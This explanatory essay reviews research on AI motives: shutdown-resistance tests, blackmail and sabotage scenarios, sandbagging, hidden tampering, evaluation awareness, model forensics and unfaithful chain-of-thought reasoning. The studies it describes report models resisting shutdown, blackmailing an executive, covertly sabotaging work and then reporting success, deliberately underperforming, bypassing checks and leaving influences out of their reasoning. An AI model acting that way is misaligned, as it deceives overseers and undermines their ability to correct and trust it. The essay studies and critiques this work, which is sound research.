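Tagliabue and Dung rely instead on the consistency of the models' behaviour. They suggest that if models only completed patterns or played whatever role the prompt called for, their behaviour should have varied more between situations. But developers work hard to give a model one consistent character, and a model that always played that character would also behave consistently. Tagliabue and Dung accept that both the pattern-completion and role-play explanations are flexible enough to fit their results.

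They also argue that if models do have welfare, these measures are more likely to miss it than to report it falsely. That seems too generous, because even a model with feelings might have learned to say and choose things that have little to do with those feelings. An experimenter could then detect a steady preference for philosophy and be wrong about what is good for the model.

Birch suggests looking beyond behaviour for what he calls deep computational markers, features of how a system processes information that theories link to consciousness. A model is less likely to have picked these up by copying how people talk. But scientists disagree about which theory is right, so it is hard to choose one to use. Keeling and colleagues add a dilemma from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. A theory that specifies details of the human brain will exclude every AI system, while one stated very generally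 may imply that trivial programs are conscious.

A more radical reply is that a system may need real wants or feelings to imitate them well enough. Keeling and colleagues take seriously the possibility, which they credit to the philosopher David Chalmers, that a system trained to predict human text comes to model the mental processes behind it. Whether a model of a process is also an instance of it depends on the process. A computer simulation of a storm produces no rain, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Wanting something may be more like addition, if Dennett is right that a being that reliably acts as if it wants something does want it. Pain seems more like the storm, though people who think pain is a kind of information processing would disagree.

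In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Murray Shanahan asks whether calling a model's behaviour "merely" role play is enough to rule out talk of consciousness. He draws on Wittgenstein to answer without treating the mind as something hidden behind behaviour. He is right to question the word "merely", but people could come to speak of models as conscious because the models are good company. A change in how we talk would therefore not be much evidence about whether a model would feel the pain it is threatened with in a test.

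### Preferences without feeling

If wanting doesn't require feeling, a model might have preferences and feel nothing. Some philosophers think that satisfying its preferences would still be good for it. On desire theories of welfare, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out. If a woman moves abroad and wants her old garden looked after, on this view she is better off if the new owners tend it, although she will never see it again. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic similarly explains Opus 5's high estimate of its own moral status by saying that the model thinks it might matter morally without being conscious.

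A chess program gives up pawns to save its queen, and it makes such trade-offs more consistently than any model in Keeling's game. Yet few people think that losing its queen is bad for the program. Defenders of desire theories can answer that the program has no desires, because a desire has to guide behaviour across many situations and connect with beliefs about how to satisfy it. Coherent choices alone don't meet that standard. On the evidence so far, Opus 4's interest in philosophical letters comes closer to meeting it than most of the results, because it appeared both in what the model said and in where it went, and partly persisted when the model had an incentive to go elsewhere. The wellbeing scores fall well short, because nobody could try to satisfy a state that changes when the prompt asks for a code block.

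The woman in the example has feelings, even if she no longer has any about this garden. It is much less clear that anything can be good or bad for a being that has never felt anything, and people who reject this can accept every result in this section without thinking that a model's welfare is at stake.

In the points game, several models abandoned the goal the user had set when they were threatened with pain or promised pleasure. Keeling and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this to steer a model away from its instructions. This would work just as well on a model that felt nothing, so a model's preferences can matter to other people whether or not it has feelings.

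## Staged tests of AI motives

In the points game, the user lost a point if the model abandoned the user's goal. Other researchers stage situations in which a disobedient model could do serious harm if the situation were real. They describe a fictional workplace in the prompt, give the model a job and some tools, such as an email account, and put a temptation or a conflict in the documents it will read. Then they watch whether it lies, sabotages the work or resists its overseers, and try to find out why.

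The reason for a model's harmful action matters because it affects the remedy. If a model deletes a safety record because it misread a file name, it has made a mistake, and clearer file names may prevent another. If it deletes the record to avoid getting caught, it will probably look for another way to hide what it did if that one is blocked. The second case is an example of *misalignment*, in which an AI system knowingly pursues something its developers or users do not want. Researchers call misalignment *scheming* when it is covert and strategic.

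### Scheming and ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare claims about AI scheming with the claims about ape language that collapsed after Terrace studied his tapes of Nim. They argue that researchers in both fields relied on striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and never said clearly what would count as evidence. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

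One anecdote comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and claimed to be blind when the worker grew curious. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the full exchange, so outsiders cannot check what else the researcher suggested.

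Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about controls is more important. In one study, models played chess against a much stronger program, and OpenAI's model o3 tried to tamper with the game in 74 per cent of matches. They accept that result. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and a model that makes an unexpected move may simply be bad at chess. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to. The researchers presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but the models may simply have been following instructions.

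Summerfield and colleagues also propose a control that few studies have run. Many staged tests give a model two conflicting instructions and report that it sometimes follows the alarming one. An experimenter could keep the conflict but make the subject harmless, for example by telling the model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence that it wants to avoid shutdown in particular. Wavering over shutdown would still be a problem in a system that people need to be able to switch off.

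Their last complaint is about researchers writing that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming". They argue that a model can take on many roles, and that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly need not be violent at home. This is a fair warning against generalising from one role to another, but it is less reassuring about what a model does within a role. An actor goes home after the play, while a model that works as a company's email assistant is always in some role, and if the company gives it a real account, it sends real emails.

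### The dispute over shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, produced one of the best-known results of this kind. It gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with shutdown. Some models did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to. The rate depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and on where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the *system prompt* (the standing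 instructions that normally come from the developer) than in the user's message. This was surprising because developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more weight.

Either a survival drive or a determination to finish the maths would explain these results. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish between these reasons by building a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

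| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the maths | 100% |

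The last version resembles the devaluation tests on rats, because a model that resists shutdown in order to finish a task should stop resisting once it has finished. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have a motive to resist. Gemini did not resist, and neither did OpenAI's o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. They also complied in every run that included the instruction about priority. The tests could have missed rare resistance, since a behaviour that occurs in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

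The instruction about priority also told Gemini to go on requesting problems. The researchers added this because Gemini sometimes did nothing at all in an attempt to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as disobedience. Part of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. It also reported that the instruction about priority did not eliminate resistance in every model it tested. The DeepMind researchers had tried Palisade's clarified wording in their set-up and found that it worked less well than their own wording. More generally, Palisade argued that an experimenter who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour. Readers therefore need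 to know how hard the experimenter searched. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this explanation is. The DeepMind researchers think the test mainly shows a risk of accidents, in which a model harms people because its instructions were unclear. If a model gets its goals from its instructions, people can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. Critics reply that a model resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what they had feared. According to the theory of *instrumental convergence*, agents with very different goals will share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. A model doesn't need to value its own survival to resist shutdown, and a rule about shutdown won't stop it from doing other unwanted things that help with its task.

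Both sides can accept the experimental results but disagree about whether instructions will keep controlling more capable models, which can't be settled by 1,000 rounds of maths problems. The DeepMind results make the test poor evidence that Gemini wants to survive. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't want to, because it may have given its instructions more weight than survival, or not believed that anyone was going to wipe it.

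### Model forensics

The DeepMind researchers first read the model's chain of thought to see how it interpreted the situation, then changed the situation to test their guess. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), including the two DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, call this *model forensics*. Its main tool is the *counterfactual experiment*, which reruns a situation with one feature changed to see whether the behaviour changes. Singh and colleagues treat the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses, because a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acts.

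Their most detailed case involves Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked Kimi to make a company's email to possible investors as persuasive as it could. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to track members of a persecuted minority. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing.

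Kimi's chain of thought mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests and the fact that few people checked its work. Singh and colleagues edited the documents to remove these considerations one at a time.

| Change to the documents | Runs in which Kimi warned the investors |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
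| Review adds that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| No statement that people rarely check the logs | 51% |
| Several of the main considerations removed together | about 3% |

They conclude that Kimi had several reasons and that ethical concern was the most important. Taking out everything troubling stopped the warnings altogether. Among the other changes in the table, switching from people to vehicles had more than twice the effect of any other single change. But that switch probably also made the business look less illegal and less risky for investors, so those concerns may explain some of the fall from 65 to 35 per cent.

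The researchers then kept the troubling review but varied the email's recipient. Kimi warned the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, new investors in 65 per cent and a company considering buying the business in 56 per cent. It warned a reporter in 29 per cent, a regulator in 23 per cent and landlords in 11 per cent. If Kimi had simply wanted to expose the abuse, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator more often. Singh and colleagues infer that it wanted to protect recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information.

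That explanation fits most of the figures, but it may not fit the board. The board could lose money, but it also has the authority to stop the surveillance, and telling it would not break the company's confidence. Changing the recipient also changes what sort of email is appropriate. A model with no wish to protect anyone might leave human rights abuses out of a message to a landlord because people don't usually mention such things to landlords.

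When the researchers asked Kimi to justify its edits as it made them, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethical concerns in 84 per cent of cases. When they later asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. The ranking matches the counterfactual experiments better than the justifications do, but an investigator with only these two self-reports would not know which to believe.

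In another case, the model DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself. In it, the copy claimed to have replaced the real questions to stop people from using the results for autonomous weapons. When asked on a form whether anything was suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7.4 per cent when the note was attributed to a human whistleblower with the same motive. R1's response therefore depended on the note's supposed author, and opposition to weapons can't be the whole explanation.

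In its chain of thought, R1 often argued that it should be consistent because it was the same model as the earlier copy. To test whether this reasoning made a difference, the researchers regenerated it without any sentences about the earlier copy, and R1 then hid the tampering in 33 per cent of runs. The effect also shrank when they deleted the note's closing appeal, "I hope you understand why I did this." R1 may have felt bound by its own past decisions, or it may have followed the appeal as a request.

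*Model Incrimination* (2026), a related paper, applies the method to six staged tasks and finds that the model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed to avoid effort. In one task, the model had to make a small change to some code, but a checking program blocked the change until the model fixed many old errors. The model bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it were avoiding work.

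*Model Incrimination* also looked for signs that the model knew its user would object. The model could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing all the errors. It may have seen nothing to hide, but it could also have suspected a test or failed to realize that a narrow review would help hide the shortcut. The paper therefore treats the result only as an absence of evidence.

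### Did o3 fail on purpose?

Model forensics has tended to replace alarming explanations with milder ones. A dispute about o3 shows how it could do so too readily.

In a test that Apollo Research originally designed, a model takes an arithmetic exam and reads in a document that if it scores above 50 per cent, its developers will not release it and will train it to forget arithmetic. Some models then get questions wrong on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. They might do this to protect their abilities, to get released, or because they took the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

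Singh and colleagues found that R1's chain of thought showed confusion about what the user wanted. They then made two sets of edits meant to remove the apparent hint without telling the model to do its best. One set included marking the passage about consequences as a note for developers. The other moved that passage into a record of past edits, with a comment that the policy still applied but models were not supposed to see the passage. Sandbagging fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent in R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero in o3. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion about the user's wishes explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models.

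A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. That study, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), varied the stated consequence of a high score. If o3 were merely treating any mention of consequences as a hint to underperform, it should have underperformed whatever the consequence was. It did so when the consequence was losing its abilities or not being released, but not when the consequence was unrelated to the model's future.

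Singh and colleagues replied that the prompt began with a statement that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be released. A high score would conflict with that statement only if it prevented release, so confusion could also explain this pattern. The objector then presented results from prompts without the statement, in which o3 still underperformed selectively. Singh and colleagues accepted that these results answered their point. They withdrew the strong wording of their conclusion about o3, for which they had never had a full chain of thought, and kept their conclusion about R1.

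They still disagree about what the two sets of edits showed. The objector thinks that some combination of edits will nearly always make a bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence that confusion caused it. Singh and colleagues point out that they designed the edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they had not searched for a combination that worked. That answers the charge of searching well, but it doesn't show that the edits removed only confusion. A passage is also less prominent in a record of past edits, so a model that wanted to avoid the consequences might have paid less attention to them there.

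The evidence therefore favours the view that at least some of o3's sandbagging was a response to the consequences themselves, though how much is unclear. The objector also warned that a model can reason its way into believing that the user wanted what it was going to do anyway. If so, confusion expressed in a chain of thought may be part of the misbehaviour.

### Twelve factors at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took up the criticisms by Summerfield and colleagues, also of the UK AI Security Institute. They published their analysis plan in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 staged environments. In one environment, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers call such acts *unsanctioned behaviour* rather than misalignment, because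 many could have innocent explanations.

The researchers varied twelve features of each environment where possible. Six were *strategic*, meaning they should matter to an agent planning how to achieve its goals. These included whether the AI's goals conflicted with people's, whether anyone threatened to replace it and whether its action would work. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant material and the date when the story was set.

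To separate the effects, they fitted an equation of this form:

chance of unsanctioned behaviour = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

The number b sets the usual rate for a given model and environment, and each c raises or lowers it according to one of the features. The equation measures effects as changes in odds, so a feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a rate of 33 per cent to about 50 per cent. Odds suit rare behaviour because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change in a model's conduct than a rise from 50 to 54 per cent.

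They then compared how well the equation fitted the data with different sets of features. If A is the improvement in fit from the strategic features alone, B from the others alone and C from all twelve, then:

strategic share = (A − B + C) ÷ 2C

With invented values of 60, 50 and 100, the share would be (60 − 50 + 100) ÷ 200, or 55 per cent. The actual share was slightly over half, with most models between 30 and 70 per cent, and showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues admit they don't know whether half is a lot. The label "strategic" is also a judgement call. They count a goal stated in the system prompt as strategic, but an obedient model with no plans of its own would also respond to such a goal.

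The results for single features are easier to interpret. Where stated goals and conflicts between goals had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. Whether the action would work made little difference, although this should matter more than almost anything to an agent that cares about results. That is some evidence that the models were responding to the drama of the situation rather than calculating consequences. But the researchers described the conflicts at length and gave only subtle clues about whether the action would work, so some models may have missed those clues.

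More capable models also tended to respond more strongly to goal conflicts. The largest effects came from recent Claude models in an environment where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a decision. In the transcripts, the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This was counted as unsanctioned, but it could well be what a careful assistant would do.

The study also dealt with a statistical problem that affects most staged tests. Models seldom misbehaved in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers had to revise the environments until models did. Suppose an experimenter writes 50 versions of a scene that threatens the model, runs each 50 times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 2 per cent in all of them. By luck, the worst version may well show 8 per cent. If the experimenter then removes the threat from that version and reruns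 it, the rate will probably fall back towards 2 per cent, and the threat will seem to have mattered when it did not. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing their revisions on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. This makes their comparisons between features more trustworthy, though they still revised the scenes until models misbehaved.

### Blackmail and sabotage

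The most famous staged test is a blackmail scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in 2025. A model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways for it to reach its goal.

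Lynch and colleagues also tried to remove the conflict between the model's goal and the company's by giving the model no explicit goal and telling it that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Finishing a task is a less convincing explanation here than in the shutdown test. The models' reasoning sometimes included explicit mentions of self-preservation, doubts about what the executive said about the replacement, or the assumption that a shutdown must be bad for the company. The researchers suspected that a mixture of these explained the blackmail.

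Later work weakened the case for a survival drive. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed a similar line, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had almost no effect on how often models blackmailed. But Claude Opus 4.1 still blackmailed 18 per cent of the time without the line, and a hint to think about his prospects would do little to excuse a person who committed blackmail.

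*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures in more recent models. One AI system plays the people and tools in each scene, and another sorts the results. The report describes models covertly sabotaging work, helping conceal fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

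In the sabotage scene, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a fictional project that will remove a model's ability to report on its own states. Gemini has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly altered the work so that the removal would have no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked whether anything was missing from its report. Gemini sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

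With 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage in this scene could plausibly be from about 34 to 74 per cent. The comparison with other models is also uneven, because the researchers developed the scene on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a few others. A scene developed on a different model might have made that model look worst. But confusion doesn't easily explain why Gemini hid the change and reported success, and its chain of thought included the reasoning that it needed to intervene subtly because the team would restart a job that it openly cancelled. This is better evidence of a knowing violation than most staged tests have produced, at least within the story.

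The fraud scene produced less consistent behaviour. In it, a company founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants to send investors a misleading notice. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the notice and removed the payment from the records. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but later defied the founder's orders by warning the investors. Describing GPT-5.5 as obedient or as honest would not predict all three results.

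### Models that suspect a test

Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked more often than any other model that the sabotage scene might be a test, doing so in 12 of 20 runs. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It affects every result in this section, because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would at work.

Summerfield and colleagues think the term "evaluation awareness" claims too much. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, but they are right that this doesn't establish that a model applies the ability to its own situation. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. However, when a model remarks during a task that the task looks like a test, it has applied the ability to its own situation. The open question is whether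 recognizing a test changes what the model does.

A model's belief about whether it is being tested probably affects its behaviour in some cases. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded, so something else in its reasoning could have influenced both its conclusion and its behaviour.

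Other models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. Kimi K2.5 did so in the investor email and in the UK AI Security Institute's run of the blackmail scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and in four of the other eight. Singh and colleagues suggest that Kimi noticed that its surroundings were artificial but could not adjust its behaviour because it had not worked out what the researchers were measuring. But Kimi might have recognised a test every time and mentioned it only sometimes, in which case the comparison doesn't show how it would act in a real office.

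A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. In the shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. It did so in 33 per cent of the runs where it disobeyed without having been told in advance to allow shutdown, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number where it disobeyed after being told. The DeepMind researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is to take the key without ending it. Piaget's children may have made a similar assumption when an adult asked them the same question twice.

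Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models acting out the misbehaviour they thought the researchers were testing for. Such a model may be trying to give the experimenter what the scenario seems to call for. If so, Gemini's sabotage could be a performance, and Lynch and colleagues say they can't rule out that the same underlying reason led it both to sabotage the work and to suspect a test. They sensibly chose as their main example a run in which Gemini did not mention a test, but it may have recognised one without saying so.

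Researchers can test the puzzle explanation by making the task less like a puzzle. They found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when its opponent was a human. This suggests that the model cheats when it thinks nobody will mind. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model can mistake real work for a game. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

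Järviniemi and colleagues studied what makes a scene look like a test to the Claude 4.5 models, which mentioned tests more than any other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Open threats and conflicts of goals, which they had expected to reveal the test, at most doubled the odds that a model would mention one. Subtler features, such as whether the model's action would work, mattered about as much. An experimenter therefore can't make a scene convincing just by removing the threats and conflicts.

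### What a counterfactual experiment cannot isolate

A counterfactual experiment is supposed to change one thing, but the experimenter controls only the text, not how the model interprets it. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it often cheated by looking up the answer. When they presented the task as a casual guessing game instead of an evaluation, cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. This drop may understate the effect of being evaluated, because the model's reasoning now treated the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating.

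An edit can also fail to have its intended effect. Singh and colleagues told R1 plainly that the arithmetic test was meant to measure its full ability. The model still underperformed in 34.9 per cent of runs, sometimes after quoting the sentence and reasoning its way around it. A researcher who looked only at the scores might have concluded that confusion did not cause the underperformance.

When a model has several reasons for an action, each can mask the effect of the others. Suppose a concern about human rights alone would lead a model to give a warning in 60 per cent of runs, and an independent concern about honesty alone would do so in 50 per cent. With both present, the model warns in 80 per cent of runs, because it fails to warn only when neither concern leads it to (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Removing the concern about honesty therefore lowers the rate by only 20 points. If the concern about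 human rights is already gone, removing the one about honesty lowers it by 50 points.

Something similar happened with Kimi K2.5. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings from 65 to 59 per cent in the original scene, but from 19 to 3 per cent after the researchers removed the main ethical, legal and honesty concerns. The effects also differ when measured in odds, which fell by a factor of about 1.3 in the first case and more than 7 in the second. An equation that gives each feature one fixed effect, like the one in *Propensity Inference*, would average over such differences.

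These experiments also measure rates, while an investigator usually wants to know why a model did something on one occasion. Given the same prompt, Kimi K2.5 warned the investors in some runs and not in others. In the secret-number task, it cheated in six of 99 runs. The researchers took the opening paragraph of its reasoning from one of those six and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of them. The paragraph was mostly about the rules and set-up of the task, and the model had produced it partly by chance, because it picks each word at random from the likely options. Editing the prompt would not have revealed how much the cheating depended on that paragraph.

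Even a perfect edit would identify a cause of the behaviour, but that cause may not be a motivating reason. If removing the persecuted minority from the text makes warnings rarer, Kimi's behaviour depends on that detail. This could be because Kimi cares about the people, because it is playing an assistant who would care, or because warnings tend to follow such passages in its training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to explain models' behaviour on a larger scale, and it explicitly makes no claim about the computation behind that behaviour.

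Nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between different experiments. Agreement is weaker evidence when the experiments share a flaw. For example, a model that suspected it was being tested in one experiment may have suspected it in all of them. A better check would use cases where the researchers already know why the model acted. One proposal is to prepare two models that take the same harmful action, one on purpose and one by mistake, and see whether an investigator can tell which is which. In a rough early attempt, both models send money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. One has instructions to divert the payment, while the other's records contain the misspelling throughout, so it cannot tell that the address is wrong.

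## Self-reports, written reasoning and internal measurements

Investigators can ask a subject why it acted, if it can talk. People and language models answer such questions readily, but their answers can be wrong, and Kimi K2.5 gave conflicting accounts of why it had warned the investors. Psychologists have long compared people's explanations with experimental results, and AI researchers now do the same with models. AI researchers can also measure what happens inside a model while it acts.

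### People's explanations of their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

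In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, since at those rates about half the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without memorising the pairs.

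Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked about the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said that the twirling had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

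Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the causes just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge her. The file varied in five respects, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each had affected their judgements. Other women, who had not read the file, guessed what the effects would be.

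The readers' reports of what influenced their judgements of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. The readers' correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed, and the outsiders did about as badly. The two groups agreed closely on all four judgements. The readers seemed to know nothing about the influences on their own judgements that an outsider could not have guessed.

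Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller added that the experimenters knew of such effects only because they had compared groups of people, while each person had seen only her own case. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that people had inspected the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. Position would then have affected their choice only by affecting which pair seemed best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning about a past choice.

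These critics have a point, because position could hardly have been anyone's motivating reason. The stockings were identical, but someone who said she chose a pair for its sheerness may have correctly reported the consideration she acted on, even if that pair seemed sheerer only because she looked at it last. This defence works less well for the job applicant, since a person could hold spilled coffee against her. People also do better on some other tasks. Adam Morris and colleagues reported in 2023 that people were fairly accurate about how much weight they had given to different features of their options.

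### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

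People noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. In the rest, people explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with those for real choices and found no clear difference in how detailed, emotional or certain they were.

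A man who says he chose a woman's photograph for her earrings, when the woman he chose wore none, cannot be reporting his reason. But the experiment doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the photograph. People gave similar explanations with and without a swap, which makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a sincere invention and an accurate memory can sound alike. People might also have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, though most of those who had reported nothing said, before learning of the swap, that they would notice such a trick, and many were surprised when told.

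Claire Petitmengin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2013, in which an interviewer sometimes helped people recall in detail how they had made their choice. With this help, about 80 per cent detected the swap, compared with about a third without it. The researchers concluded that people can learn to observe their own decisions. The interview may instead have helped people remember the face they had chosen, which would be enough to detect a swap whether or not they knew why they had preferred that face.

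### Reasons that a model leaves out

A language model's chain of thought can help produce its answer as well as explain it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked its chain of thought for any mention of using the hint.

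After correcting for random changes of answer, the researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the hint was presented as an answer the model had gained unauthorised access to, Claude mentioned using it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

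A hint, unlike the position of a pair of stockings, could be a model's reason for its answer. A student who copied a professor's answer and wrote out a different justification would mislead the reader. But a model can take a hint into account without writing anything down, just as a person can add 2 and 3 without saying the steps aloud. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models hints that they could use only by working through something difficult. The models' chains of thought almost always revealed the hint. So a chain of thought is more likely to show a harmful act if the act requires long planning. If it doesn't mention a simple influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent.

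Researchers have also found omissions that do not depend on planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* reports a case in which a model had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 runs, and in its chain of thought, it explained that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only four of 30 runs, so the show's fame was not enough to explain the choice.

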